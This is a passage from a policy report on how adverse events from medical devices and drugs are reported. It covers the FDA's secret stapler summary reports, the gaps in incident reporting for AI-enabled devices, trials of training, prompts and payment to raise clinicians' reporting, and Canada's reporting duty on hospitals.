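Even the full count would not have provided a failure rate, because it does not include the number of operations. The FDA's review of published studies found a median malfunction rate of 1.8%, according to MedTech Dive. Still, a surgeon who expects occasional failures can prepare for them. The FDA's *Safe Use of Surgical Staplers and Staples* (2021) advises surgeons to have a way to control the blood vessel if the stapler fails.

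Surgeons also could not compare brands fairly. Covidien reported most of its malfunctions in the summaries, while Ethicon said it reported its own individually. If so, a surgeon searching MAUDE could have concluded that Ethicon's staplers failed more often, even if they did not. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, told Kaiser Health News that sales representatives could show doctors a printout of only the public reports. The exemption may have given companies that used it a commercial advantage over those that reported openly.

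The end of the exemption distorted the public record in the opposite direction. Medtronic filed about 1,000 public reports of staple injuries and malfunctions in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018. Much of the increase probably came from events that the company would previously have put in a spreadsheet, but someone watching MAUDE might have thought that the staples had suddenly become dangerous or that publicity had led to more reporting.

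### What the FDA did about staplers

The FDA had received the stapler summaries all along, but took most of its actions after reporters began asking about them. Kaiser Health News filed its first requests for exemption records in September 2018. The FDA withdrew the staplers' exemption in February 2019, and in March, after the investigation appeared, it wrote to doctors about the risks. In April it proposed moving staplers for internal use from class I, the lowest-risk class, to class II.

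The FDA's expert panel unanimously supported reclassifying internal surgical staplers, and the agency completed the change in October 2021. *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021) requires manufacturers to submit new internal staplers for review before sale, test how well people can use them, and label them with specific warnings.

The FDA attributed the reclassification to wider use of staplers and a growing number of adverse events. That may partly explain it, but the agency had evidence of a problem much earlier. In a 2004 surgical journal article, FDA official Lori Brown counted more than 5,100 stapler reports from the first 28 months of summaries and called 112 publicly reported deaths between 1994 and 2001 a "reason for concern". The FDA reclassified staplers 17 years later. The timing suggests that publicity hastened the decision,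 although it doesn't prove that the agency would otherwise have done nothing.

### Reported, public and analysed

Covidien's summaries show why it is important to distinguish between reporting an event, publishing the report and analysing it. Covidien had reported the malfunctions in them to the FDA, so they count towards completeness just as individual reports do. A researcher who compared hospital records with MAUDE might have accused the company of failing to report them, when it was using a method the FDA had approved. Most of Philips's early foam complaints, by contrast, had not reached the FDA in any form.

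The FDA published the ASR data in June 2019. Kaiser Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* put the total at 5.7 million incidents, counting each report number once, while ICIJ reported more than 6 million. Blood glucose meters accounted for 2.4 million and dental implants for 2.1 million, together almost four-fifths of Kaiser Health News' total. Common complaints about the meters included incorrect messages, loss of power and damage before first use. This supports the FDA's argument that much of the material was repetitive.

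The more worrying parts of the data included nearly half a million reports on breast implants and more than 66,000 on staplers. Pharm3r found that 44% of the devices in the ASR data were implants, compared with 10% in MAUDE, and that the ASR devices were more likely to have been part of the most serious class of recall.

Publication did not make all of this information usable. The FDA left out the codes for what had happened to patients. Madris Kinard of Device Events, then known as Madris Tomes, pointed out that a breast implant report might mention a "biocompatibility" problem without showing whether the patient had developed lymphoma (a cancer of the immune system) or needed a replacement implant. Lenz (2019) noted in *FDA Updates MDR Program in an Effort to Increase Transparency* that the data also came as compressed files, one for each year.

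It is harder to establish how closely the FDA analysed the summaries. The agency said it reviewed them and contacted manufacturers when it found an event that was ineligible for summary reporting. But Kaiser Health News found 176 deaths in the data, 59 of them ineligible, and companies appeared to have corrected only eight of the 59 in later summaries. The FDA replied that some of the ineligible reports were mistakes, that it had sometimes required a separate public report, and that ineligible deaths made up just 0.001% of the data.

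The percentage is correct but irrelevant, because a death should be the easiest error to find. Each line had a column for the type of event, so a simple computer search could have found every death. Yet after Medtronic included a death connected with an insulin pump in a summary in autumn 2018, the FDA apparently took months to ask the company about it. Medtronic said the patient had died of a stroke and pneumonia, and that the pump was not responsible.

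The FDA also did not consistently disclose exemption reports to the outside experts who advised it on particular devices, according to Kaiser Health News.

### What replaced the programme

The FDA had started to wind the programme down before the investigation. Shuren's *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* says that from 2017 manufacturers had to accompany each summary with a public report in MAUDE giving the number of events. But in the first nine months of 2018 the FDA still accepted more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports through the programme, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The agency formally ended the programme in June 2019 by revoking the exemptions of the last 13 manufacturers. Press coverage probably hastened an end that was already likely, and it prompted Scott Gottlieb,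 then FDA commissioner, to promise to release the old data.

The replacement, the Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting programme, began in August 2018. It covers only malfunctions, so companies must report deaths and serious injuries individually. When the data were released in 2019, more than 5,600 device types, 87% of the total, were eligible, and their makers did not need to apply.

Each summary covers a single brand, model and type of problem, according to FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program*. It states the number of malfunctions and appears in MAUDE. FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program for Manufacturers* (2018) requires it to describe the malfunctions in about as much detail as an individual report would. A manufacturer must return to individual reports during an urgent public health problem or a recall over a health risk, and when a new type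 of malfunction first occurs. The FDA can exclude a manufacturer that breaks the rules.

In a pilot, this format reduced the number of reports by more than 87%. That is a large reduction for an agency that receives over two million device reports a year, most of them about malfunctions, according to RAPS.

The new programme has two main drawbacks. First, the information arrives later. If a manufacturer learns of a malfunction on 1 January, an individual report is due by 31 January, but a summary is not due until 30 April. Second, a summary of 156 malfunctions appears in MAUDE as one report, so anyone who counts reports without checking how many malfunctions each one covers will badly underestimate the total.

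The FDA also kept another exemption, for devices that medical societies track in registries. Edwards Lifesciences used it to report more than 1,800 deaths of patients with its Sapien 3 heart valve between 2016 and early 2019. A single filing could cover as many as 297 deaths. Edwards said the arrangement prevented duplicate reports and that the registry tracked every patient with the valve. A complete registry is a better basis for calculating death rates than MAUDE, but the public filings contained almost no detail. The FDA was still accepting these summaries in late 2019.

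### Whether summaries need to be secret

Kessler made a good case for summaries. Reviewers reading thousands of nearly identical reports may miss an unusual one, and a table of totals can reveal a trend that nobody would notice in separate complaints, such as the black specks in Philips's machines. Companies also save the cost of preparing each report. These reasons support grouping reports but don't justify hiding them. The 2018 programme keeps most of the savings and puts a description and a count in the public database.

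Secrecy protects patients' private information and companies' trade secrets, although the FDA can remove both before publication. It also makes people less likely to mistake a raw count of reports for a measure of danger. The strongest argument for secrecy may be that companies report more candidly when only the regulator will see their reports. We cannot tell from the ASR programme whether they do, because its members were legally required to report either way and the FDA did not compare their reporting with that of similar companies outside the programme.

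The harm from secrecy is easier to demonstrate. Surgeons lacked information about a tool they used regularly, and outsiders could not check whether the FDA was acting on what it knew. A freedom of information request could take up to two years. Reporters found the deaths that were ineligible for summary reporting within days of the data's release. The confidentiality rules in the American AI laws will largely prevent this kind of check.

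## AI-enabled medical devices in the FDA's incident database

Unlike the stapler summaries, reports about medical devices that use AI mostly go into the public database, but there are few such reports, and they seldom show whether the AI was at fault. These devices include software that looks for tumours on scans, heart monitors that classify rhythms, and navigation systems for surgeons. Because they are both AI systems and regulated devices, their reports are direct evidence of how a device reporting system handles AI failures. The FDA had authorised more than 1,350 of these devices by January 2026, according to *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026).

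### Most AI devices have no reports at all

Reports involving AI-enabled devices are hard to count. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 regulatory databases worldwide and found that most did not mark which devices use AI. The FDA keeps a separate list, but Ong and colleagues questioned whether all the devices they checked belonged on it, and the agency says the list is incomplete. Researchers therefore have to match the names of devices and manufacturers to reports, and their totals differ.

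In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports to AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2010 to 2023. For comparison, manufacturers filed 4.4 million reports about devices of all kinds in the 40 months that Everhart's team studied. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports, concerning 36 of the 691 devices it covered (5.2%).

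A low count does not prove that companies are withholding reports. Software that reads images cannot burn or cut anyone, and some of these devices are new or little used. Recalls offer a better test, because a recall means that something needed correcting. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices, of which 43 had been recalled by August 2024. They searched for problems with each device in MAUDE and in the safety notices of 18 European countries:

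| Where the researchers found a problem | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Both MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 |
| Neither | 826 | 22 |

Of the 43 recalled devices, 29 (67%) had no matching report in MAUDE. Some of those recalls may have followed a company's own tests, before any reportable event, and a search by name will miss some reports. Still, faults in AI devices evidently did not usually come to light through incident reports.

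The number of reports may also understate the number of malfunctions, because 552 of the 903 devices were eligible for the FDA's malfunction summary programme.

### What the reports describe

Of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues examined, 594 (63%) involve two products: a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. The five most reported product types account for 87%. The paper's breakdown by product type does not support its statement that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports. Price repeats a similar figure.

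Babic and colleagues point out that the makers of these two products may be more diligent about reporting, so this concentration does not mean that the products are unusually bad. Many of the glucose monitor reports concerned mistakes by users, one of whom had used expired test strips. The only two deaths in the data also involved the monitor, but according to the reports, the device was not responsible for either.

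Reports about AI devices also leave out more information than device reports in general:

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Device reports generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% figure may be too high, since the paper's own counts give 65%. Some locations may also be missing because people use the glucose monitor at home. But missing locations matter more for AI than for most devices, because a system that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients or scanners. According to Price, Jessica Handley and colleagues also found that MAUDE reports lacked detailed information about algorithms.

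Most of the reports that do give details are not about the AI. An analysis of 266 reports from 2015 to 2021 traced 82% of them to problems getting data into the device, mostly mechanical or electrical failures in a single model of mammography machine. Algorithm errors were the main cause in only 25 reports (9%). Of the 266 reports, 16% described actual harm and 4% described near misses (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026, *From model failure to system harm*). Problems with how people used the device were rare, but they were about four times as likely to harm a patient as device faults. For example, several people having heart attacks were reassured by a "normal" result from a home heart monitor that could not detect heart attacks.

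A more recent count had similar results. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

The most serious case Reuters described shows that a report may establish very little. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In roughly its first three years on the market, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Its maker added machine learning in 2021, and by November 2025 the FDA had received at least 100 more reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. At least ten people had been injured, and two who suffered strokes are suing.

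The reports alone cannot settle whether the AI contributed to injuries, although they look like strong evidence that it did. Surgeons may have used the system more often after 2021, which MAUDE would not show, and the lawsuits may have prompted more reports. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

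Outsiders often have to rely on the manufacturer's account. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that the device had missed an event in only one case. It attributed some of the others to data display problems, but declined to explain each case fully.

### Why AI errors do not look like reportable events

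*AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* notes that failure to connect an event with a device is a familiar reason for poor reporting. AI makes the connection harder to see. A nurse can see that a pump has stopped, but a wrong answer from an AI system looks exactly like a right one. A clinician also usually makes the final decision, so if it turns out badly, colleagues are likely to attribute the outcome to the clinician's misjudgment.

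Some AI errors cannot be identified from a single patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device has not necessarily malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives 100 patients the same 80% estimate and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong.

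Worse performance in one group of patients is hidden in the same way. Suppose a tool checks scans from 1,000 people with cancer, of whom 900 belong to group A and 100 to group B:

- in group A it finds 828 cancers and misses 72 (8%);
- in group B it finds 70 and misses 30 (30%);
- overall it finds 898 of 1,000, or about 90%.

Even if the hospital reported every miss, most of the reports would concern group A. The problem appears only when someone divides the misses by the number of patients in each group, and MAUDE does not contain those patient numbers. Often there is no baseline for comparison either. Price cites a study of 903 AI devices in which fewer than a third had published results by sex and fewer than a quarter by age.

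Performance can also decline without any change to the software. When the coronavirus pandemic began, tools for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) became much less accurate because hospitals were suddenly full of a different kind of patient. No part had broken, and the failure did not happen on a single day. Doctors may also quietly stop using a tool they find unhelpful, and the rules do not require anyone to report that a product is useless.

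The categories on the reporting form are only part of the problem. Many of the 27 main problem codes that Ren and colleagues used describe physical faults, such as electrical failure, overheating or contamination, but others cover software, incorrect output and problems with use. These three codes were recorded most often for recalled AI devices. A company that recognises a wrong output can therefore report it, but the codes are much less useful for a decline in accuracy that shows up only across hundreds of patients.

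The FDA planned to replace MAUDE in May 2026 with a new platform, AEMS, that also covers drugs and vaccines. Combining the databases may make them easier to search, but it does not help anyone recognise an AI error.

### A missed tumour, from scan to report

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool that marks possible tumours on chest scans. In March the tool fails to mark a small tumour, and the radiologist misses it too. In September the patient comes back with a cough, and a new scan shows advanced cancer. Several things must happen before the FDA hears about the tool's mistake:

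1. A doctor looks at the March scan again and sees that the tumour was visible.
2. Someone finds out what the tool displayed in March. If the hospital kept only the radiologist's written findings, it may be impossible to tell whether the tool missed the tumour or the radiologist dismissed a correct mark.
3. Someone at the hospital considers that the tool may have contributed to the delay, even though the radiologist was responsible for the diagnosis.
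4. The hospital decides that the delay caused a serious injury, and tells the manufacturer within ten work days.
5. The manufacturer decides that the event is reportable, and files within 30 days.

An injury can be reportable without a malfunction, so the manufacturer could not avoid reporting just by arguing that an occasional miss is normal for a tool advertised as finding 90% of tumours. However, a doctor on the company's staff could conclude that the tool did not contribute to the injury, since the radiologist was supposed to read the whole scan anyway. If that conclusion is reasonable, the company does not have to report it.

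If a second radiologist spots the tumour the same afternoon, the patient is unharmed and the hospital has no duty to report. The manufacturer then probably never hears about the case. If it does, it must decide whether one miss is a malfunction when the tool is expected to miss one tumour in ten. The near misses that could give the earliest warning are therefore the least likely to be reported.

Some diagnostic errors do get reported. In January 2019 a hospital patient received a negative result from HeartFlow, a system that uses scans to assess blood flow in the heart's arteries. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and another scan showed that the first result had been wrong. The manufacturer reported an injury, then found that an analyst, not the software, had made the mistake.

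Babic and colleagues treat this as a misclassified report and a sign of over-reporting. That seems too harsh, since the device rules cover injuries that involve human error as well as faulty equipment. But they are right that the report would mislead anyone counting injuries from AI. The error was also unusually easy to discover, because a later test contradicted the first. Many patients with a false negative have no second test, or have one so much later that nobody thinks to compare the two.

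### Who could notice, and what it would cost

Price argues that MAUDE would be inadequate for AI even if everyone obeyed the reporting rules, because it collects reports of individual failures that somebody has recognised. The FDA might still not learn that a tool had become less accurate or worked badly for older patients. Detecting those problems requires active surveillance, in which someone regularly compares the tool's outputs with what turned out to be true.

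Individual clinicians are poorly placed to report AI errors, because someone who has accepted a wrong answer is unlikely to report it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which deliberately biased AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing clinicians an image-based explanation of the AI's answer did not significantly reduce this effect.

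Hospitals are better placed to monitor AI because they hold both its outputs and the patients' later records. But Price points out that insurers rarely pay for monitoring, so poorer hospitals may be unable to afford it and richer ones have little reason to do it. Companies that supply software to many hospitals can compare results across them. Epic, the largest American vendor of electronic medical records, already pools patient data from hospitals that agree to share it. Price worries that Epic would then gain most of the benefit. Some of Epic's algorithms have also performed badly in new settings.

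Reviewing records can find errors that incident reports would probably miss. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that reviewers checked 1,469 consultations at 16 Kenyan clinics in which clinicians had used a language model. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no serious adverse events that the investigators attributed to the AI. A regulator that waited for serious injuries might therefore not have learned of the harmful advice.

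Price wants the FDA to build continuous performance monitoring into its standards, and wants hospitals and developers to share what works as well as what fails. In autumn 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure real-world performance. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months if they have significantly changed a system's training data or the conditions in which it is used. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients received similar results.

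Cost is the most serious objection. The World Health Organization, which also favours this kind of monitoring, has warned that it needs significant investment, because someone must establish the right answer for enough patients to check the AI's performance. Price cites an estimate of $90,000 to validate a single kidney tool and fit it into one health system's work. Price suggests that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, could pay hospitals for using AI on condition that they share performance data. That could work, but if the payments did not cover the cost, small hospitals would have a reason to avoid the monitoring or the AI.

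Another objection is that companies and hospitals will invest less in improving AI if they must share what they learn. Price doubts this, because hospitals mainly want better care and working out how to fit a tool into a ward is fairly cheap. But Price calls this an intuition, and it is more convincing for hospitals than for developers, who compete on performance. Price also argues that the government could make sharing trade secrets a condition of future approvals and funding, which would avoid most legal claims that it had taken private property.

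Babic and colleagues partly acknowledge a weakness in the quarterly updates, which is that a manufacturer may not know that the patients using its product have changed. They also suggest independent investigations of deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report. This would make the reports more accurate, but the investigations would be hard to finish within 30 days, and the present system deliberately accepts early reports based on suspicion.

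Analysing more data would also take more people. According to Reuters, one FDA unit that assesses AI in devices had about 40 AI scientists in early 2025 and then lost about 15 of them to layoffs and departures. Another, which wrote policy on these devices, lost about a third of its staff of around 30. Two former employees told Reuters that the workload of some device reviewers had nearly doubled. The Department of Health and Human Services says the FDA is still recruiting AI specialists and applies the same standards to AI devices as to any other product.

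## Trials of training, reminders and payment for clinicians

Clinicians fail to report many harmful events that are much easier to recognise than an AI error, and researchers have tested several ways to increase reporting. Nearly all of these experiments concern adverse drug reactions, which doctors, nurses and pharmacists report to a medicines regulator or a regional centre working for one. Some of the results probably apply to devices too, because clinicians give similar reasons for not reporting device problems.

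### Training works, but the effect fades

*An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Figueiras, Herdeiro and colleagues, 2006) reports the best-known trial, which tested one-hour training visits and included every national health service doctor in northern Portugal. The researchers randomized whole areas, which made trained doctors less likely to pass on what they had learned to doctors in the comparison group. They offered training to the 1,388 doctors in four areas and used the 5,063 doctors in the other 11 areas for comparison. Over the next 13 to 16 months, the training increased reporting about tenfold (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 27.5).

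The interval is wide because there were few reports. According to Herdeiro's (2005) doctoral thesis on the same trial, *Improving Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Portuguese Health Professional*, doctors in the training areas filed 14 reports before the visits and 161 afterwards, while the comparison group filed 79 and 82. Even after training, doctors in the training areas filed only about one report a year for every ten doctors. Roughly half of the doctors offered training attended, but the analysis included everyone offered it, so the effect on those who attended was probably larger.

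More than half of the 161 reports arrived in the first four months:

| Time since training | Reports from training areas | Reporting rate compared with untrained doctors, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 4 | 95 | 23.3 times |
| Months 5 to 8 | 27 | 6.6 times |
| Months 9 to 12 | 27 | 5.0 times |
| Months 13 to 16 (incomplete) | 12 | 4.7 times (not statistically significant) |

The researchers designed the training around beliefs that an earlier survey had linked with not reporting, such as that really serious reactions are already well documented when a drug goes on sale, and that a doctor should report a reaction only when sure that the drug caused it. Handing out blank report forms may also have helped. Reporting rose about 15-fold where trainers did this and between four- and five-fold where they did not. Most of this advantage disappeared after four months, and the comparison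 is uncertain because the group without forms filed only 31 reports after training.

Herdeiro, Polónia and colleagues (2008), in *Improving the Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, found that similar visits to pharmacists also increased their reporting, by almost sixfold, and that the difference remained statistically significant for eight months.

A repeat of the trial in north-west Spain had a much weaker result. Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of An Educational Intervention to Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting*, assigned 2,120 doctors to group sessions, printed material and a report form, and 3,614 to a comparison group. Reporting was 2.3 times as high as expected in the first four months, but only 1.04 times as high in the next four. The researchers suggested that there was less room for improvement because Spanish doctors already reported more. That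 can explain only part of the difference, because the Spanish doctors started at 28 reports per 1,000 doctors a year, far below the 100 or so that the Portuguese doctors reached after training.

An Israeli trial, *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* (2020), found that lectures, posters and reminders increased reports many times over, but the number then gradually declined. However, the trial compared one trained hospital with two others, and counted reports from paper binders only at the trained one. According to a later meta-analysis, *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance to improve the knowledge, attitude and the report*, the trained staff scored no better than the others on knowledge of reporting, so the posters and reminders may have increased reporting more than the lectures did.

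### A second round of training

If the effect of training fades, the training can be repeated. The Portuguese centre did this from 2007, but the two accounts of the results are hard to reconcile.

Herdeiro, Ribeiro-Vaz and colleagues (2012), in *Workshop- and Telephone-Based Interventions to Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting*, randomised 6,579 doctors. Those assigned to workshops discussed a real case and practised reporting it on the form. Over the next 20 months, they reported adverse reactions four times as often as the comparison group, and serious reactions nearly seven times as often. Telephone interviews about reporting had an effect only in the first four months. The paper's confidence interval for the workshops, 3.86 to 4.08, looks far too narrow for 438 doctors who rarely report.

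Ribeiro-Vaz, Santos and Cruz-Correia (2016), in *Promoting adverse drug reaction reporting*, studied the same programme, this time including pharmacists, and compared reports in the two years before and after each measure. After the first workshops, in 2004, yearly reports rose from 24 to 257 and then fell to 68. After the second round, they rose from 40 to 106 and then fell to 30, fewer than before that round. Staff at most of the institutions were less receptive the second time because they already knew the subject and did not think they needed another workshop.

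The randomised comparison is the better design, since a change over time can have many causes. Both results could be correct if reporting among untrained doctors was falling. Even so, a yearly workshop may not keep reporting at the level reached after the first one.

### Forms that fill themselves in

Training relies on busy clinicians remembering to do something they seldom do. Another approach is to prompt them at the right moment and do most of the paperwork for them. A Boston pilot called ASTER tried this with 26 clinicians for about five months from December 2008. When a clinician stopped a patient's medicine, the electronic record system prompted them to say whether a side effect was the reason, filled in a form with details from the patient's file and sent it to the FDA. The drug company Pfizer sponsored the study, according to Nextgov's *E-Records Capture Drug Reactions* (2010).

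*Secondary use of electronic health record data* (Linder and colleagues, 2010) found that the clinicians sent 217 reports, about eight per clinician, and that a report took 53 seconds on average. Of the 23 clinicians who answered a survey, 21 had sent the FDA no reports in the previous year. There was no comparison group, but it is hard to think of anything besides the prompt that would have increased reporting so much so quickly. The pilot was too short to show whether clinicians would start dismissing the prompts once they were used to them.

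The reports were less useful than one might expect from their number. The clinicians classed 23% of the reactions as serious, while a computer algorithm classed only 4% that way. FDA staff then reviewed the reports, and Brajovic, PiazzaHepp and colleagues (2012), in *Quality assessment of spontaneous triggered adverse event reports*, found that most described reactions already listed on the drug's label. Almost every report contained laboratory results, but the relevant ones were often missing or contradictory, as were the dates needed to check that the patient took the drug before the reaction began. Many reports also lacked an informative description of what had happened. Clinicians still have to explain why they suspect the drug, even when software copies details such as the patient's weight from the record.

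A link to the reporting form is a weaker version of the same idea, because the clinician still has to think of reporting. Starting in December 2007, the Portuguese centre had links added to the electronic records of 22 hospitals. Reports increased slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

### Payment, praise and fines

The evidence on payment comes from small or uncontrolled studies. For six months, doctors in one Swedish county received two lottery tickets for each drug reaction they reported. Reports rose by 59% from the same months a year earlier, to 57, while reports in a comparison county did not change. The increase was about 21 reports, and with only two counties, a local event could explain some of it. Four-fifths of the doctors who answered a survey did not think a small reward would be useful, which suggests that people are poor judges of what would make them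 report.

From 2009, the First Affiliated Hospital of Zhengzhou University in China paid staff 20 yuan for each drug reaction they reported and fined them 50 yuan for each one they withheld. The median number of reports a year rose from 29 in 2006–2008 to 277 in 2009–2011 and 666 in 2012–2014 (Chang, Xi and colleagues, 2017, *A time series analysis of the effects of financial incentives*). The increase lasted six years, far longer than any training effect, though the payments also continued throughout. The study had no comparison hospital, and new rules on managing drug reactions also contributed to the increase, so it cannot isolate the effect of the money. A fine for withholding a report works only if somebody else finds the event, and the search for unreported reactions may have mattered more than the fine itself.

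Public recognition can also increase reporting. In January 2016, a large Saudi hospital began praising staff who reported and nominating them for a monthly award. Reports rose from 167 in 2015 to 800 in 2016, according to *Adverse drug reaction reporting in a large tertiary hospital* (2018), but only 39 of the 800 concerned serious reactions. Clinical pharmacists filed 700 reports, 20 of them about serious reactions, while physicians filed 21, 14 of them about serious reactions. An award for reporting may mainly encourage people who can easily report minor events. A hospital that wanted more reports of serious harm would have done better to concentrate on its physicians.

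### Local contacts and feedback

Giving one person in a hospital responsibility for reports might avoid the need to keep reminding everyone else. The Royal Liverpool Hospital set up such a scheme at the end of 1984. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists could all start a report, and a staff pharmacist and a clinical pharmacologist reviewed new reports every week. They sent the national drug safety committee only the reports about serious reactions or drugs under special monitoring. The hospital had 14 reports in 1984 and then 76, 102 and 94 in the following three years, according to *Adverse drug reactions* (1989). This is a before-and-after count, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed. But reports did not fall sharply as they did after the training visits, perhaps because the pharmacist was still there.

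The Portuguese centre also sent its own staff to hospital allergy departments regularly to collect cases. They completed the forms under a doctor's supervision, so the doctor only had to sign. Four doctors in three departments produced 321 reports in two years, more than the 265 extra reports that followed the first workshops, which about 900 people had attended. But allergy patients are not typical, and many reports about them can distort a database.

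There is much less evidence on feedback, although clinicians often complain that they hear nothing after reporting. *Understanding causes of incomplete reports of adverse drug reactions* interviewed health workers in Uganda, who said that lack of feedback discouraged them. One had reported several cases of lost libido in patients taking a new HIV drug, saw no result and eventually stopped. Such interviews make it plausible that feedback would increase reporting, but they cannot show by how much. The Swedish lottery study did not test feedback, because doctors received the usual personal reply whether or not they got tickets.

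### How the measures compare

Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals*, a review for the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that assesses medical evidence, found 15 studies good enough to include. Eight were randomised trials. Six tracked reporting over time with no comparison group, so something else may have caused the changes they found. The review compared each measure with usual practice:

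| Measure | Reports compared with usual practice | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training session with a reminder card and report form | 3.0 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.9; five studies) | Low |
| Questions about drug reactions added to the hospital discharge form | 2.1 times (1.1 to 3.8; one study) | Low |
| Information letters, links in electronic records, clinical pharmacists, or packages that include payment | Unclear | Very low |

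Routledge and Bracchi (2023) compared earlier reviews in *Improving the spontaneous reporting of suspected adverse drug reactions* and found that training has the best evidence, but that researchers have also studied it most. Li, Zaidi and colleagues (2019) estimated in another review, *Effectiveness of interventions to improve adverse drug reaction reporting by healthcare professionals*, that traditional training increased reporting 4.4 times, but the confidence interval, from 0.7 to 8.2, included no effect.

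Even a threefold increase in reporting may leave most events unreported. In Hazell and Shakir's review, the median share of drug reactions reported was 6%. If training tripled that share to 18%, more than four in five reactions would still go unreported. After a few months, the share may well fall back to nearly 6%.

### More reports are not always more useful

A regulator learns little from more reports of a side effect already on the label, so the better studies counted serious reactions and "unexpected" ones, meaning those whose nature or severity the label does not describe. In the first Portuguese trial, reports of serious reactions from the training areas rose from 8 to 56, and reports of unexpected ones from 3 to 45. The serious share of reports fell from 57% to 35% because training increased reports of minor reactions even more.

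The Portuguese centre's later comparison shows how much the measures differed. Each figure is the change between the two years before a measure and the two years after:

| Measure | All reports | Serious reactions | Unexpected reactions | Cost per extra report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff visits to allergy departments | +321 | +274 | +123 | €2 |
| First workshops (2004) | +265 | +126 | +134 | €20 |
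| Links in electronic records | +136 | +70 | +3 | €16 |
| Telephone interviews (2007) | +48 | +28 | +1 | €42 |
| Second workshops (2007) | +42 | −8 | −7 | €124 |

These counts are uncontrolled, some of the measures overlapped, and a few of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. The links were good value per additional report, but they brought in only three more reports of unexpected reactions, at about €700 each. They made reporting easier for people who already knew what they wanted to report, whereas the first workshops may have persuaded doctors that a doubtful case was worth reporting.

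An unexpected reaction may come from the patient's illness rather than the drug, so it is not necessarily a new danger. Figueiras and colleagues partly addressed this by counting reports in which the drug was the definite or probable cause, and these rose almost ninefold. But Shalviri and colleagues found that none of the 15 studies in their review had counted false reports. These results also do not show that the extra reports led a regulator to a hazard it would otherwise have missed. That would be difficult to test, because a new hazard may emerge only once every few years and from reports by many hospitals.

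### What carries over to devices

Training could probably correct some of the mistaken beliefs that keep device injuries from being reported. The physicians who did not think morcellator injuries were reportable misunderstood what they should report, as did the Portuguese doctors who thought they had to be certain about the cause. But trainers can correct a mistake only if they know about it, and the FDA did not clarify that morcellator injuries were reportable until after the injuries had become public.

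Prompts would be harder to transfer. ASTER worked because stopping a drug leaves an entry in the electronic record that software can detect. The early removal of an implant or an unplanned second operation could also trigger a prompt. But a nurse who replaces a faulty pump may leave no such entry, so prompts would miss many malfunctions that harmed nobody.

Paying for each device report could easily backfire. The FDA already has plenty of malfunction reports but lacks good reports from hospitals about serious harm. The Saudi results suggest that a reward for every report would mainly bring in more minor ones. Paying only for reports of serious or unexpected events would make more sense, though somebody would have to check which reports qualified.

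Device reports also take a longer route to the regulator. In the Portuguese trials, doctors and pharmacists reported directly to the regional centre. An American surgeon's account of a device injury normally has to go through the hospital and the manufacturer first, so training the surgeon would achieve little if either failed to pass it on.

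## Canada's hospital duty, sentinel hospitals and implant registries

Other reforms have targeted institutions instead of individual clinicians. Canada made hospitals report directly to the national regulator. The FDA recruited a few hundred American facilities to report more carefully than the rest. Australian surgeons set up a registry that records nearly every joint replacement, whether or not anything goes wrong.

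### Canada's duty on hospitals

Since 16 December 2019, Canadian hospitals have had to report serious drug reactions and medical device incidents under a 2014 act known as Vanessa's Law. Health Canada, the federal health department, had accepted voluntary reports since 1965. Reporting stayed low despite simpler forms, training modules and publicity, according to the Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations* (2019), which sets out the government's reasons for the new rules.

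The Canadian rules avoid some weak points of the American ones. A hospital reports straight to Health Canada, so a manufacturer cannot delay the report. The duty also covers incidents that harmed nobody but could cause harm if they happened again, which American hospitals need not report. Staff do not have to establish that the device caused the incident, although a hospital need not report an incident if it has documents showing that the device worked as intended and did not contribute to the harm, as MedTech Dive noted.

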